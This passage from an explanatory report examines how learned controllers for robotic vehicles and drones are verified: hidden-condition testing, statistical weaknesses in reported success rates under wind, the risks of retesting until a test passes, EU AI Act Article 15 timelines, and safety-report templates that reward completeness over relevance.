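5. **Verification.** The verification team runs its own tests.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the controller inside the complete system and log its errors.

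The verification team ran 500 missions with random starts and 250 in which the vehicle began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The brackets below give 95% intervals calculated from the published percentages.

| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% (56% to 65%) | 57.6% (51% to 64%) |
| Spends at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
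| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% (4% to 8%) | 7.6% (5% to 12%) |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements from random starts but fails the first two of them near the obstacle. They recommend returning to stage 3, and the vehicle never reaches stage 6. The hidden plan exposed a weakness that the developers' own tests had not revealed.

The evidence for the random starts is also weaker than it looks, because it clearly shows only that the vehicle meets the collision requirement. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 missions is compatible with a true rate of 56%, so it does not establish that the vehicle reaches 60%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps on each mission, but the tests report an average. If half the missions spent no time there and half spent 31 steps, the average would be 15.5, yet half the missions would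 break the limit. Supporting the claim requires the number of missions that exceeded 20 steps.

As a further check, the verification team built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 more runs and analysed it with a program called PRISM. The model gave a success rate of 60.4%. Because those runs used the same controller and simulator, the agreement with the earlier result shows that the simplification preserved the vehicle's simulated behaviour, but it is little evidence of how a real vehicle would behave. The printed formulas swap two labels, so the first requirement, read literally, is that a collision occurs in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning. A reviewer could spot the error because the paper defines its labels.

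### Retesting in the wind that caused the failure

Requirements are only as good as the list of hazards behind them. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control and not only as broken parts. Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted it for learned controllers in these steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as injury or a wrecked drone, and the hazards that lead to them.
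2. Divide the mission into phases. The drone's were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.
3. For each phase, ask what happens if the controller fails to act, acts when it should not, acts too early or late, or stops too soon.
4. Disturb the controller in each phase and look for these errors.
5. Restrict the conditions of use, or change the training, and repeat.

To test obstacle avoidance, the team ran 20 episodes at each of five wind speeds. The drone succeeded in 100% of episodes with no wind and at 2.25 metres per second, 95% at 4.5, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. They concluded that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, among obstacles like those in training.

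That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With 19 successes in 20 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as 25%. According to the paper, the drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres even without wind, although it never hit the tree. Yet the slides describe the windless condition as "minimum separation maintained". A separate entry for safety-limit violations would have exposed this disagreement.

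To improve the drone, the team trained it for 3 million steps at each wind level and added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper defers the results to later work, but according to the slides, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The slides don't give the wind speed or the number of episodes in the second test. If that test also had 20 episodes, an improvement from 11 successes to 19 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The penalty may also have contributed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training with wind.

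A second test in the same wind is statistically independent if its episodes are new, and it is worth reporting because it can show that the team repaired a known weakness. But the drone has now trained at all five wind speeds in the original test, so testing at those speeds again cannot show how it handles wind that its designers did not prepare it for. A claim about wind in general needs tests in other conditions, such as gusts, new directions and speeds between the training levels. Ideally, a separate team would choose these conditions and keep them hidden, as in AMLAS-RL. The drone also needs to repeat the tests it passed before, since retraining may have made its landings worse.

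Repeated testing weakens the evidence further. Suppose the team retrains and retests until the drone succeeds in at least 19 of 20 episodes, but the retraining has no effect and the true success rate stays at 85%. The drone would have about an 18% chance of passing any one test, and about a 62% chance of passing at least one of five. The report should therefore list every round, including the failed ones, and base its final figure on a test that did not influence the decision to stop retraining.

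### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this partly through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not list specific disturbances or set a pass mark. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. A report with disturbance curves and a list of untested conditions would supply much of this information.

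These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before many were due to begin in August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Many learned controllers will fall under other rules. The same law moved machinery to a part of the AI Act that leaves the details to legislation for each sector. The Act already treated cars and aircraft this way. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will go into the EU's Machinery Regulation, so many industrial robots will be subject to that regulation and not directly to Article 15. The European Commission's *AI Act* page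 lists safety components of critical infrastructure among high-risk uses, so a learned controller that protects a power grid from overload could come under Article 15 in December 2027.

Technical standards are supposed to turn the general duty into specific tests, but they were still unfinished in July 2026. That month, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) noted that the delay would give the EU's standards committee time to publish them. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers. Until then, providers have to choose and justify their own disturbances, measures and limits.

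### Complete but irrelevant reports

A critic could object that any template rewards completeness over relevance. A laboratory can fill in every field with results from easy disturbances that its machine will never meet, and its report will look better than one with two relevant tests and several entries marked "untested". Atreya and colleagues raise a related worry about evaluation in general, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Developers will try to complete every field if regulators or customers judge reports by how many are filled.

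A precise entry in a safety report can still be weak evidence of safety, as in the stove-button test. The test's limit of 140 newtons comes from a technical specification for robots that work beside people, but the robots were pressing a button. The number of violations, though accurate, is therefore of little help in judging whether either robot would injure someone.

The best way to organise the evidence is to work backwards from the intended use. The hazard analysis comes first, each hazard leads to a claim, and each claim determines which tests the report needs. Tests that support no claim can go in an appendix, but a hazard without a test stays in the main table, marked "untested", because the gap should weaken the safety case. Nobody should turn the number of filled fields into a score.

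This answers only part of the objection, because people can also miss hazards. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their process isn't guaranteed to find every way to fail. A reviewer who did not build the controller may notice what its developers overlooked, and fixed fields make this easier because an omission stands out more in a table than in prose. Domae and colleagues found the missing intervention counts this way. Reviewers still need to know the setting, whether it is a forest, a power grid or a city street. A report on a delivery drone, for example, needs at least one reader who knows how wind behaves among trees.
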